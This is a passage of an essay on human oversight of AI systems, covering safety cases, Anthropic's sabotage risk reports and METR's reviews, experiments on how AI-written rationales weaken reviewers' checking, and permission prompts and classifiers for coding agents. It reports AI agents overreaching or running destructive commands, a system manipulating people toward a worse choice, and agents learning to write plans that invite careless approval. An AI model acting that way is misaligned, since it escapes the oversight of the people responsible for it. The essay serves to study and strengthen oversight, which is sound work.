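Haddon-Cave calls safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. He endorsed an article by Tim Kelly, a safety engineer at the University of York, on the traps that make them fail. One is to treat the document as the goal. Another is to start it after the design is final, when problems are too expensive to fix and can only be explained away. Kelly also warns that many organisations train people to write safety cases but not to challenge them.

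Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, doubts that better practice is enough. After advising the US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, she examined safety cases in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) and opposed making them the basis of US regulation. The first reason she gave in a 2014 summary on an engineers' mailing list was confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. A person whose job is to argue that a system is safe has a strong incentive to look for such evidence. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to write a safety case free of this bias.

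Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020), who defend safety cases, accept that confirmation bias is a credible concern. They reject some other criticisms, including the claim that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development. They also argue that people could ask for the same proof of effectiveness for any other safety activity.

The Nimrod can be used to argue for or against safety cases. Two of the three organisations barely read the document, so its failure is weak evidence of how well safety cases work when people do read them. But if the method depends on careful readers, it can't be relied on to fix shallow approval. Whether to use a safety case also depends on the alternative. A fixed rule, such as a minimum distance between fuel pipes and hot ducts, is easier to check than a long argument, but engineers have to understand the hazard well enough to write the rule. When nobody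 does, an organisation has little choice but to make an argument and have someone attack it.

### Written cases from AI developers

AI developers are mostly in that second position, and some have begun to write similar documents. In October 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a pilot report on the risk that its deployed models might contribute to a catastrophe by acting on their own. Anthropic judged the risk to be very low but not negligible. It also published an internal review of the report and an external one, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities.

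Anthropic published two more written cases in February 2026, one on sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6 and a broader *Risk Report* (2026). The *Risk Report* is organised much like a safety case. For sabotage, it describes how the harm could occur and then makes numbered claims. One is about what to expect from earlier models and from the way Anthropic trains them, and another is about how the model behaved in tests before release.

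METR reviewed the sabotage report and the section of the broader report on the risk of AI systems automating AI research. It read an unredacted version of the sabotage report, which already makes its review more thorough than QinetiQ's. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly, but that more analysis would help in some places. METR then reviewed a revised version that Anthropic sent. When METR (2026) published both reviews in March, it still expected Anthropic to update the public version to match the revision.

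METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found a weak point in the broader report's evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 had done so well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work that the tests could no longer show how capable it was, so Anthropic based its conclusion mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

People who work with a model every day may notice things that tests miss, so asking the staff has an advantage over the Nimrod case, where nobody asked the crews. But these staff work for the company that wants to deploy the model, and there are few of them. Even if all 16 were a random sample and had given the same answer, up to about 17% of their colleagues might disagree.

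Timing also limited the external reviews. The pilot report covered models Anthropic had already deployed, and METR's review of the broader report drew partly on impressions of Claude Opus 4.6 from its public use. The reviews could therefore lead Anthropic to correct its arguments or add safeguards, but they came too late to stop the original release. The Nimrod safety case also covered an aircraft already in service, which makes it tempting to start by assuming the aircraft is "safe anyway".

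External review isn't guaranteed either. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint members of the company's board, may request an outside review of the company's risk reports. Zvi (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not requested one for the August 2026 report, and he thinks it should next time.

METR has also tried writing the assessment itself. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the risks from AI agents used inside their companies. An outside author has less reason to start from the conclusion that a company's systems are safe. But Haddon-Cave's complaint about consultants applies here, because outsiders may not know how staff actually use a system. They need access to those staff as well as the company's documents.

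METR's reviews show that an outsider read these cases and got at least one changed, but they don't show how many serious errors METR missed. A developer could measure that by planting errors in a case, such as a claim about a safeguard that doesn't exist.

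## AI recommendations that arrive with reasons attached

An AI system can write a fluent case for its own plan in seconds, whereas the Nimrod safety case took four years to write. A reviewer who has to give reasons for approving the plan can copy the reasons the system gave.

Suppose an AI's plan to move a company's customer records comes with a note explaining that step 14 deletes the old backups "to avoid conflicting copies". If the reviewer pastes this into the box for reasons, it won't look like boilerplate, because it refers to this particular plan. The explanation may even be true, but it leaves out that nobody has tested the new database. An auditor who reads it will learn how the AI justified the plan, but not whether the reviewer examined it.

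Reasons supplied by the AI can also make rejecting a plan more work than approving it, even when a company requires written reasons for both. The AI's rationale normally supports its own plan, so the reviewer can copy reasons for approving but has to compose reasons for rejecting. In practice, the rule then works like one that requires reasons only for rejection.

Other reviewers will read the rationale and sincerely agree with it. That would be fine if reading a rationale helped people notice when the AI was wrong.

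### Screening proposals for an innovation prize

Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, tested this at MIT Solve, which runs annual competitions for social ventures. They had 228 people screen 48 real entries to a global health competition. Seventy-two of the screeners were experts, meaning they worked for MIT Solve, sponsored it or reviewed for it. The screeners decided whether each entry was good enough for the next round, using both factual and subjective criteria.

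For some entries, screeners had no AI assistance. For others, they saw a recommendation from the language model GPT-4 to pass or fail the entry, either alone or with a written rationale. The rationale was plausible text that GPT-4 had generated in the same way as the recommendation, and it did not reveal how the model had reached that recommendation.

Screeners with either kind of AI assistance were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry. When GPT-4 recommended failing an entry on a matter of opinion, screeners followed it 12 points more often if they also saw a rationale. The rationale made no significant difference when GPT-4 recommended passing an entry or failing it on a matter of fact. Experts and non-experts responded in much the same way. (Expertise may protect people better in other fields. Zewe (2026), in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*,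 reports that clinicians were more likely than non-experts to catch an AI's mistakes about skin cancer.)

According to the current abstract, which the research group TECHNIS published for a webinar in November 2026, recommendations without rationales improved the screeners' decisions, while recommendations with rationales did not. Rationales made screeners reject many more entries that an independent expert panel would have advanced. Before the researchers made this comparison with the experts, an early summary, the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Future of Decision-Making*, described the screeners with AI as "more discerning" because they rejected more entries, which a higher rejection rate can't show.

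The abstract calls this increase in false negatives substantial but doesn't give error rates for the three conditions. *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* (2026), a summary by the technology consultancy Okoone, adds that rationales reduced the opposite error, advancing entries that the experts would have rejected. It also reports that screeners agreed with GPT-4 about 75% of the time in both AI conditions, compared with 54% among screeners who never saw its recommendation. The two AI groups therefore made different mistakes despite agreeing with GPT-4 at about the same rate.

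*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), an intermediate version of the paper, found that rationales swayed screeners most when they were persuasive and consistent across criteria. The screeners seem to have treated a coherent story as a sign of a correct decision. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes the current paper's conclusion that rationales work "by substituting persuasive text for independent verification".

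This is good evidence that a rationale can stop people from checking, but weaker evidence that it makes them approve bad plans. The harmful rationales in this experiment were reasons to reject an entry, whereas an AI system that proposes a plan will give reasons to approve it. It may be easier to persuade people to reject an entry than to approve one, because they tend to give negative information more weight and a rejected entry can't fail later and embarrass anyone. The researchers had also asked GPT-4 to list criteria for failure, so it may have made a more detailed case against entries than for them.

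Rationales may have been useful where screeners could check them. Mouse-tracking data showed that screeners who clicked more on GPT-4's factual objections were more likely to override them, especially when they had a rationale to read. But screeners who already disagreed with GPT-4 may have clicked more because they were looking for support for their view.

### Evidence compared with verdicts

If a persuasive argument discourages checking, reviewers may do better with the evidence behind it. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested which parts of an AI's answer help people and which mislead them. Raters judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. The researchers built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict with a confidence score.

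Across 1,918 sentences, the AI was right 87.7% of the time and individual raters 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the majority verdict of several raters was right 71.3% of the time. The researchers therefore tested different kinds of assistance on these sentences, with about 72 raters for each. Without assistance, individual raters correctly judged 71.3% of the sentences that the AI got right and 61.5% of those it got wrong. The table shows how assistance changed these rates.

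| What raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | Better (79.3%) | No clear change (64.0%) |
| Verdict only | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence score | Better | Worse |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | Better (86%) | Worse |
| Two full answers arguing for opposite verdicts | No clear change | No clear change |

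The full answer helped most when it was right and did the most harm when it was wrong, so it did not significantly improve accuracy overall. Search results with quotations did improve it. The interface warned raters in several places that the AI's summary and evidence could mislead them, but the warnings evidently weren't enough.

Jain and colleagues then let the AI decide the sentences it was confident about and gave the rest to raters who saw only search results and quotations. This combination was right 91.3% of the time, more often than the AI alone. In a later round, after raters had gained practice, they were no longer more accurate with the quotations than without help, and seeing the full answer with a confidence score made them less accurate than having no help.

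For plan review, this suggests showing people the test log and the relevant lines of code before any argument about them. Reviewers also have to look at this material, and an explanation can make that less likely. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), a fact-checking experiment with 208 people, participants used the underlying documents less often when they also had a written explanation. They went back to the documents when the explanation seemed insufficient or flawed. That helps with obviously bad explanations, but reviewers mainly need protection from bad explanations that sound convincing.

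Other experiments find smaller effects. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without an explanation and 37.7% with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that explanations, whether persuasive or not, did not meaningfully change accuracy compared with a prediction alone. An exploratory analysis suggested that the more persuasive explanations may have made people worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

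SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes a more dramatic result from an experiment by Cohen, Kraus and colleagues. People caught 16.2% of an AI's mistakes when it explained itself and 37.5% when it gave only a probability of being right. The result is tentative because the differences between the experiment's four conditions narrowly missed significance (p = 0.055) after the researchers revised their statistics.

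Explanations seldom help people catch errors, partly because checking them can take as much work as doing the task. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* gives the example of a reading test in which checking the AI's summary and explanation was as hard as reading the passage, and people mostly accepted the AI's answer. They are more likely to engage with an explanation that is simpler than the task.

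### Choosing not to see the reasons

Reviewers may also avoid an explanation because they would rather not know what it contains. *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) describes a test of this by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School, in which 2,512 people acted as loan officers. They reviewed pairs of real requests for $10,000 loans from unemployed people who needed money for living expenses. An AI system predicted that one borrower in each pair had less than a 10% chance of defaulting and the other had more than a 90% chance. Participants could follow its recommendation or approve both loans, and they could look at the factors behind its prediction before deciding.

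Many participants chose not to look at the explanation, although it could have revealed that race or gender had influenced the rating. They were most likely to skip it when their bonus depended on the borrower repaying the loan. The explanation could do little to increase that bonus, but it could make them feel bad about earning it.

Chan's participants didn't have to justify their decisions. Having to do so might have made them read the explanations, but it could also give people another motive to avoid them. "The system predicts a 90% risk of default" is a true and specific reason, and a loan officer can write it without knowing what the prediction is based on. An officer who opens the explanation and finds that race played a part can no longer write that sentence comfortably. A form that accepts the AI's prediction as a reason is therefore easiest to fill in for officers who know least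 about it. The form could instead ask which factor contributed most to the prediction, which officers can't answer without opening the explanation.

Seeing an explanation may also weaken the sense of responsibility that a justification requirement is supposed to strengthen. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) report an experiment in which 200 people classified prices with an AI's help. Explanations led participants to trust the AI's competence more and to attribute more responsibility to it. Both attitudes were associated with abandoning a correct first judgment for a wrong recommendation. Apart from these attitudes, people who found the system more transparent were less likely to make this mistake. The researchers varied only whether participants saw explanations, not how much they trusted the AI or felt responsible, so the cause of the mistakes is less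 certain than the experiment's design might suggest.

### Students who had to justify each decision

*Think Before You Accept* reports a direct test of written reasons for accepting or rejecting AI suggestions. Students in a data science course at a US university spent 20 minutes writing a short research proposal. GPT-4.1 then gave each student eight suggestions for improving the proposal, four of which the researchers had designed to be flawed. One cited an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references, another recommended irrelevant data, a third misstated what the results would mean, and the last suggested a structure that didn't suit a proposal.

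The main comparison involved 129 students. All of them decided which suggestions to accept, but only one group had to write a reason for each decision.

| | Flawed suggestions accepted | Sound suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No reasons required | 65% | 81% |
| Reasons required for accepting and rejecting | 41% | 86% |

Students who had to give reasons accepted far fewer flawed suggestions and no fewer sound ones. Their ability to tell the two apart, measured by *d′*, rose from roughly 0.5 to 1.3. They had to give a reason whether they accepted or rejected a suggestion, so the extra effort gave them no particular motive to reject. This is the expected result if writing made them examine the suggestions more closely.

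The students' reasons were often superficial, and some revealed gaps in their knowledge of the subject. Hoffmann's experiments on imaginary bugs had also found little connection between how well people explained a judgment and how accurate it was. An organisation that stopped requiring reasons because they were poor could therefore lose a real benefit.

The experiment tested students under favorable conditions. They judged suggestions about their own work, which they knew well, and they did it once, in class, before a discussion of the same topic. Even so, students who had to write reasons accepted two in five flawed suggestions. A reviewer reading the two-hundredth plan of the month may behave more like the doctors in Riyadh.

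### When AI writes the reviewer's reasons

If the benefit comes from writing the reasons, reviewers may lose it when an AI system writes them instead. Academic peer review is a useful case because reviewers already have to write a report explaining why they recommend accepting or rejecting a paper. Editors tend to treat a thorough report as a sign that the reviewer read the paper carefully.

A Harvard study of feedback on unpublished papers shows how unreliable that sign has become. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) reports that former journal editors and an AI judge both preferred AI-written reviews to those by well-paid experts in the large majority of cases. *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (EconoTimes, 2026), which appears to describe the same study, notes that the researchers whose papers were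 reviewed still rated most of the human reports highly. The AI judge was OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and Anthropic's Claude wrote the AI reviews. The study tested feedback for improving a draft, not decisions about what to publish.

Better feedback helps someone revising a draft, whoever wrote it. But it matters who wrote the feedback when an organisation uses it to check on the reviewer. If auditors grade written reasons for thoroughness, as raters did in the forecasting tournament, reviewers who have an AI system write their reasons may well get the best grades.

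Two reviewers could submit the same text after doing very different work. One reads the plan, notes two problems, decides they are tolerable and has an AI system turn the notes into paragraphs. The other presses "approve" and asks the system to explain why the plan is sound. This is bolstering, but the reviewer doesn't have to find the arguments. In Liu's experiment with Chinese judges, bias grew stronger when judges left the writing to another person. This gives some reason to worry about leaving it to an AI system, though the experiment didn't involve one.

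Software that detects machine-written text can't distinguish between these two reviewers, because an AI system wrote both texts. It can also flag people who wrote their own reasons. Suppose a detector flags 90% of machine-written reasons and 2% of human-written ones. If 200 of 1,000 reasons are machine-written, it will flag 180 of them and 16 of the others. If only 20 are machine-written, it will flag 18 of them and about 20 of the others, so more than half of the flagged reasons will be human-written. An organisation would learn more by checking whether the reviewer opened the test log than by analysing the style of the prose.

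### Changing when and how to ask

A company could instead ask reviewers for a judgment before they see the AI's rationale. Jain and colleagues cite work by Buçinca and others showing that people rely less on wrong AI advice when they have to make an initial decision before seeing it. People in that kind of test can attempt the question themselves, but a reviewer can't easily do the same with a plan, because it would mean writing another one. The reviewer can read the plan with the rationale hidden, then record whether they would approve it and what worries them most.

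Reviewers who give a judgment before reading the AI's rationale may bolster that judgment if they expect to defend it, as people did in Tetlock's 1989 experiment. It may be safer to treat the first judgment as a private draft that nobody will grade. If the software stores these drafts anonymously, the company can still use plans with planted flaws to count how often the rationale turned a correct judgment into a wrong one.

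Extra thinking steps also don't always help. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), an AI system steered people towards a hotel that was more expensive and worse rated, and 50% of the comparison group chose it. A timely warning cut this to 13%. When the researchers added a step to the warning that was meant to force people to think, the result no longer differed significantly from the comparison group. It didn't differ significantly from the warning alone either, so the step may have done no harm, but there is no sign that it helped.

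Another option is to ask for the strongest objection to the plan. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested something similar with 192 people who answered difficult questions with the help of a language model. The model answered 75% of the questions correctly, and participants knew it was usually but not always right. Half of them first read arguments the model had written for both possible answers. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but no more accurate overall.

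That can happen because the model was right much more often than it was wrong. If reading both sides raised accuracy by 12 points on the quarter of questions the model got wrong, a 4-point loss on the rest would cancel the gain. The trade may still be worthwhile for plan approval, because approving a disastrous plan can do far more harm than delaying three sound ones.

In that experiment, as in the Google DeepMind test with two opposing answers, the AI wrote the arguments and people only read them. Neither tested reviewers who had to think of the objection themselves, which is closer to pre-emptive self-criticism. The wording of the question put to reviewers probably matters. A reviewer can answer "Do you have any concerns?" with "no", whereas "What is most likely to go wrong, and what did you check to rule it out?" requires a risk and a piece of evidence. The reviewer can get the risk from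 an AI system, but an auditor can still verify whether the check took place.

A company could also quiz reviewers on the plan's details, such as which step is irreversible. None of the experiments described here tested this. The closest is the DeepMind condition that gave raters quotations without a verdict, which suggests that people can use specific facts well when they aren't also given a conclusion.

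A reviewer can paste questions about the text of a plan into the same AI system that wrote it, and can also answer them all correctly without noticing what the plan leaves out. Questions about the world outside the plan are harder to evade. To answer "When did someone last restore the records from this backup?", the reviewer has to check a log or ask a colleague, and if the answer is "never", they have found the flaw. Each such question has to be quick to answer, or the reviewer will have a reason to guess. Someone also has to know enough about the subject, in this case databases, to think of the question.

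## Permission prompts for AI coding agents

A coding agent is an AI system that reads and edits a developer's files, runs commands and keeps working until it finishes a task. Its user may have to approve dozens of actions a day, which leaves little time to explain any of them. The software records what people approve, so there is better evidence here than in most fields about how people respond to approval requests.

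### Commands and plans

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes several permission modes for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks permission before most actions that edit files, reach the network or run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). The developer can approve or refuse, and for some tools can also choose "Yes, and don't ask again", according to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*. In plan mode, the agent explores the code and presents a plan for approval before it edits anything.

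Approving a command means judging one specific action, often with very little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which draws on 290 reports about agents and users' files, gives the example of "python3 setup.py". The command looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains. A developer could read the prompt carefully and still miss the danger, because the prompt shows only the command, not its effects. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line.

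A plan lists the agent's intended steps in order, so the reviewer can judge whether the approach makes sense. But the agent chooses the actual commands later. "Update the customer table" could turn into a command that changes one column or overwrites all of them. Plan approval therefore also needs some check on the individual commands, though not necessarily by a person.

### Anthropic's test of manual approval

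In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default in Claude Code for most individual and team subscribers. In this mode, a second AI model, the classifier, reviews actions in place of the user. It is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. When it blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual prompts.

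Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains why Anthropic made the change. Users had been approving 97% of permission prompts. To find out whether they would notice a dangerous one, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers worked in a test environment on what they knew only as a coding study, aware that they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran if they did. Anthropic also tested the classifier on the same commands.

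| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 (89%) |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 (11%) |
| Total | 143 (13.6%) | 910 (86.4%) | 1,053 |

The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier let through. Keeping this kind of manual review as a second check behind the classifier would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

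The testers had no code of their own at risk, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer working on a real project. But they knew somebody was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. That looks like fatigue, although people who click quickly also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, which may explain part of the drop.

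The experiment shows that the classifier caught far more of the dangerous commands than the testers did. It doesn't show how much better the classifier is at telling dangerous commands from safe ones, because Anthropic doesn't report how often it blocked safe commands. The company's data from real use are harder to interpret. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and Anthropic's documentation recommends Manual mode for sensitive work, where a mistake is likely to do more damage. Anthropic also benefits commercially when its agent stops less often.

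People did much better in an experiment by Yan, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). Participants supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the agent was supposed to do. Those who approved each action individually let through 40.3% of the overreaching actions and stopped about 60%. They had only 18 actions to judge and no other task.

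Another group in Yan's experiment had an automated reviewer. Judging by the figures, it referred all seven overreaching actions to the participants, who then approved 46.1% of them. A third group wrote standing rules in advance and did worst. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of these rules just required the agent to ask, so a person still had to decide at the moment of action. An automated check that only refers dangerous actions to a person is therefore no safer than that person's review.

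### What a high approval rate can show

An approval rate of 97% doesn't prove that people aren't reading the prompts, because most commands an agent proposes are safe and should be approved. If 30 of 1,000 commands deserve refusal, a reviewer who refuses exactly those 30 has the same 97% approval rate as one who refuses 30 at random and catches, on average, about one of the bad ones.

Changes in the approval rate are just as ambiguous. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) put the rate at 93% in March 2026. By August, users may have become less careful, or the agent may have been proposing fewer bad commands.

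The planted commands are much better evidence of shallow approval, because the right answer is known. If the testers refused ordinary commands about 3% of the time, as Claude Code's users do, their *d′* was about 0.8, which means they could tell planted commands from ordinary ones, but only weakly.

Users reject plans far more often than commands, turning down 39% of the plans Claude presented in Anthropic's data. This suggests that people engage more with plans, which are rarer and easier to understand. But rejecting a plan is also the natural way to ask for a different feature or a simpler design, so the higher rate doesn't show that users catch dangerous plans more often.

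Surveys of developers also suggest shallow approval, though they rely on self-reports. In Salerno and colleagues' survey of software practitioners, 47.7% believed they read permission prompts carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. The researchers warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference, which makes it risky to offer "don't ask again" after many approvals in a row.

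Developers who review code carefully may still approve permission prompts without close review. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions without close review (70%, against 43%), even after the researchers allowed for how much people used agents.

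However, developers who inspected diffs, which show changes line by line, were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to sensitive files. The survey can't show that the diffs made them more careful, but a diff at least gives a reviewer something concrete to check.

### Tired reviewers and automated checks

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the problem gets worse with time because "oversight degrades the overseer". People who hand their work to an agent get less practice at it, so they lose the skill they need to judge what the agent does. Because they only watch, they also lose track of what is going on, yet they have to step in when something unusual happens. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an "irony of automation" in 1983.

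Training could add to the problem because developers of AI systems often treat a user's approval as a sign of success. A tired reviewer approves plans that are confidently worded and easy to skim, so a system trained on those approvals may learn to write more such plans, which make careless approval easier. Mitchell and colleagues present this feedback loop as a possibility that nobody has measured in a coding agent. Much of their evidence about declining skills comes from other kinds of work.

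Their proposals go well beyond asking reviewers to concentrate:

- The agent completes a logical unit of work and shows the whole batch as a diff, instead of asking about each step.
- Software checks whatever doesn't require human judgment.
- Companies enforce breaks, rotate reviewers and have them regularly do the underlying work without AI.
- Companies watch for warning signs, such as reviewers who spend no more time on complicated plans than on simple ones.

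Auto mode is meant to address the same fatigue by reducing the number of prompts. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* says that reviewing every command becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours, and that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions. Manual prompts had also stopped protecting many users. 25% of interactive sessions were starting in a mode that skips permission checks, so the realistic alternative to the classifier in those sessions was no review.

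The two positions overlap, because Mitchell and colleagues also want software to take over routine checks. They differ mainly on how this affects the person reviewing. Someone who sees three requests a day may examine each one properly, but someone who rarely sees a command may forget what a dangerous one looks like, and Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems (the ones customers are using).

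Developers' reasons for intervening in an agent's work suggest that people are better suited to reviewing plans, and classifiers to checking long runs of commands. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they intervened, 65% said the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, 54% that it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and 51% that it had changed more than they had requested. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. People know what they wanted, while a classifier has to infer it, and they can often see a mismatch in the plan.

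### What written reasons would cost

If a developer receives 100 prompts a day and spends two minutes writing a reason for each, the writing takes 200 minutes, more than 40% of an eight-hour day. Writing reasons for only the three most consequential plans would take six minutes.

Either is worthwhile only if the writing helps to catch enough flaws. The table uses illustrative figures: one command in 1,000 and one consequential plan in 20 has a serious flaw, and writing a reason raises the chance of catching it by 20 percentage points.

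| | Every command | Three plans a day |
|---|---|---|
| Writing time per day | 200 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Reasons written per extra flaw caught | 5,000 | 100 |
| Writing time per extra flaw caught | 167 hours | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| Working days per extra flaw caught | 50 | 33 |

On these assumptions, requiring written reasons for the three plans produces more extra catches than requiring them for the 100 commands, with 3% of the effort. The comparison favors the commands because it assumes that people think as carefully about the hundredth reason of the day as the first, whereas hospital doctors who had to explain thousands of overrides typed "CCCC".

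Developers can also avoid prompts more easily than doctors can. In Anthropic's data, 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Requiring a two-minute written justification at every prompt would give the rest good reason to do the same.

The two minutes don't include reading the plan, which may take much longer. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that even the company's non-technical staff would need half the working week to read everything their agents produce. A company that wants good reasons for three plans therefore has to give staff enough time to read all three.

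### Which approvals, and who reads the reasons

The most obvious candidates for these safeguards are plans that are hard to undo or that affect more than the developer's own computer, such as deleting data, changing a production system, granting access or sending information outside the company. Developers seem likely to accept this, since 65% of respondents in the survey by Wu and colleagues wanted the agent to check in before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code.

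As far as possible, fixed rules should determine which plans need written reasons. An agent choosing among its own plans may leave out one it has misunderstood, and a busy reviewer will select very few. Three plans a day is the maximum, so a day of harmless changes might need no written reasons. It would also help to include an occasional routine plan at random, in case the rules have missed a kind of danger.

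Reviewers should have to give reasons for rejecting these plans as well, or the rule will push them to reject more. Approval should also expire if the agent departs substantially from the plan. An automated check could compare each command with the approved plan and send the plan back to the reviewer when a command no longer matches it.

A reader can check a written reason against an agent's actions only if those actions were logged. Only 20% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues said they logged or audited their agents' actions.

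Whoever reads the written reasons should understand the system and have no stake in finishing the task quickly. An engineer from another team could do this, and the role could rotate every few weeks so that developers don't learn one person's tastes. If ten developers each write three reasons a day, reading a random tenth of them at five minutes each takes 15 minutes a day.

Someone reading the written reasons for an approval shouldn't rely on how convincing they sound. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in causal inference analyse data with a coding agent and recommend a policy. A coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour for each of several decisions. The specialists followed the agent on 86% of the analytical decisions, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When they had to justify their choices afterward,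 77% repeated the agent's talking points, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent at all.

Neither option was wrong, so following the agent wasn't a mistake. The specialists also explained themselves only after finishing, so the trial doesn't show what they would have done if they had known about the questions from the start. But it does show that an expert's account can contain the agent's argument without revealing where it came from. The person reading the reasons should have the agent's own rationale beside them and look for something that isn't in it, such as a test the reviewer ran. (How the form words its request matters here too.)

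### Scoring reviewers by what happens later

Hybrid accountability, which worked reasonably well in forecasting, suits software teams because many results arrive within days. A company can link each approval to the change it allowed, then record whether the tests passed, whether anyone had to reverse the change and whether it caused an incident in the following month.

An agent can also test a rejected plan by carrying it out in an isolated copy of the system, where it can't hurt anyone. This is impossible in most other fields. If everything works, the rejection may have been a mistake. Some reasons to reject a plan, such as a privacy problem or a design that will be painful to maintain, won't show up in a trial, so a person still has to look at the doubtful cases.

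These results accumulate slowly. At three plans a day, a reviewer judges about 660 a year. If one in 20 is flawed, that is 33 flawed plans. A reviewer who catches 70% of them will stop about 23, and one who catches 50% will stop 16 or 17, a difference just short of statistical significance. Reviewers may also get plans of very different difficulty. Giving everyone the same planted plans would make the comparison fairer and quicker.

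Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that people will aim for whatever the company measures. If a company scores reviewers by how many of their changes are reversed, for instance, reviewers may become reluctant to reverse a bad one. They would feel less pressure to manipulate the scores if the company used them to decide who needs a break or more training rather than to set pay.

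### Open-source rules about explaining AI-written code

Some open-source projects already require people to explain AI-written code. *You can contribute if you* (2026) examines projects' policies on AI contributions. All 34 projects that allow such contributions under conditions require the contributor to understand the code. Several also require contributors to write their own change descriptions and replies to reviewers, even if an AI system wrote the code.

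*AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) quotes the policy of Storybook, a tool for building user interfaces, under which contributors "should be able to explain every line of the code". Ghostty, a terminal program, requires the human in the loop to fully understand all of the code. Of the 118 policies in the study, 51% require contributors to disclose that they used AI.

Projects are often stricter about AI use in conversation than in code. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) found that 76.2% of 281 AI policies permit AI-generated contributions, but 27.8% ban AI from comments, discussions and code reviews. Such a ban is hard to enforce, but it makes clear that when a maintainer (someone who helps run the project) asks why a function exists, a person should answer.

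These rules apply to the contributor, not the maintainer who accepts the change. That partly makes sense, because the contributor was the first person to accept the agent's code and should have examined it before passing it on. The contributor also has to answer to knowledgeable people who can ask follow-up questions, which is much harder than filling in a text box. But the maintainer can still merge the change with a click. No project or company appears to require whoever finally accepts AI-written code to explain why, and no published results appear to show whether the rules for contributors have reduced flaws.

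### The experiment nobody has run

No controlled study appears to have tested requiring people to give written reasons for approving a coding agent's plans. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) identifies a similar gap in research on "cognitive forcing", meaning steps that make people stop and think before they accept an AI's output. There is good evidence that these steps work with simpler decision aids, but nobody has tested whether they also work for changes made by autonomous agents.

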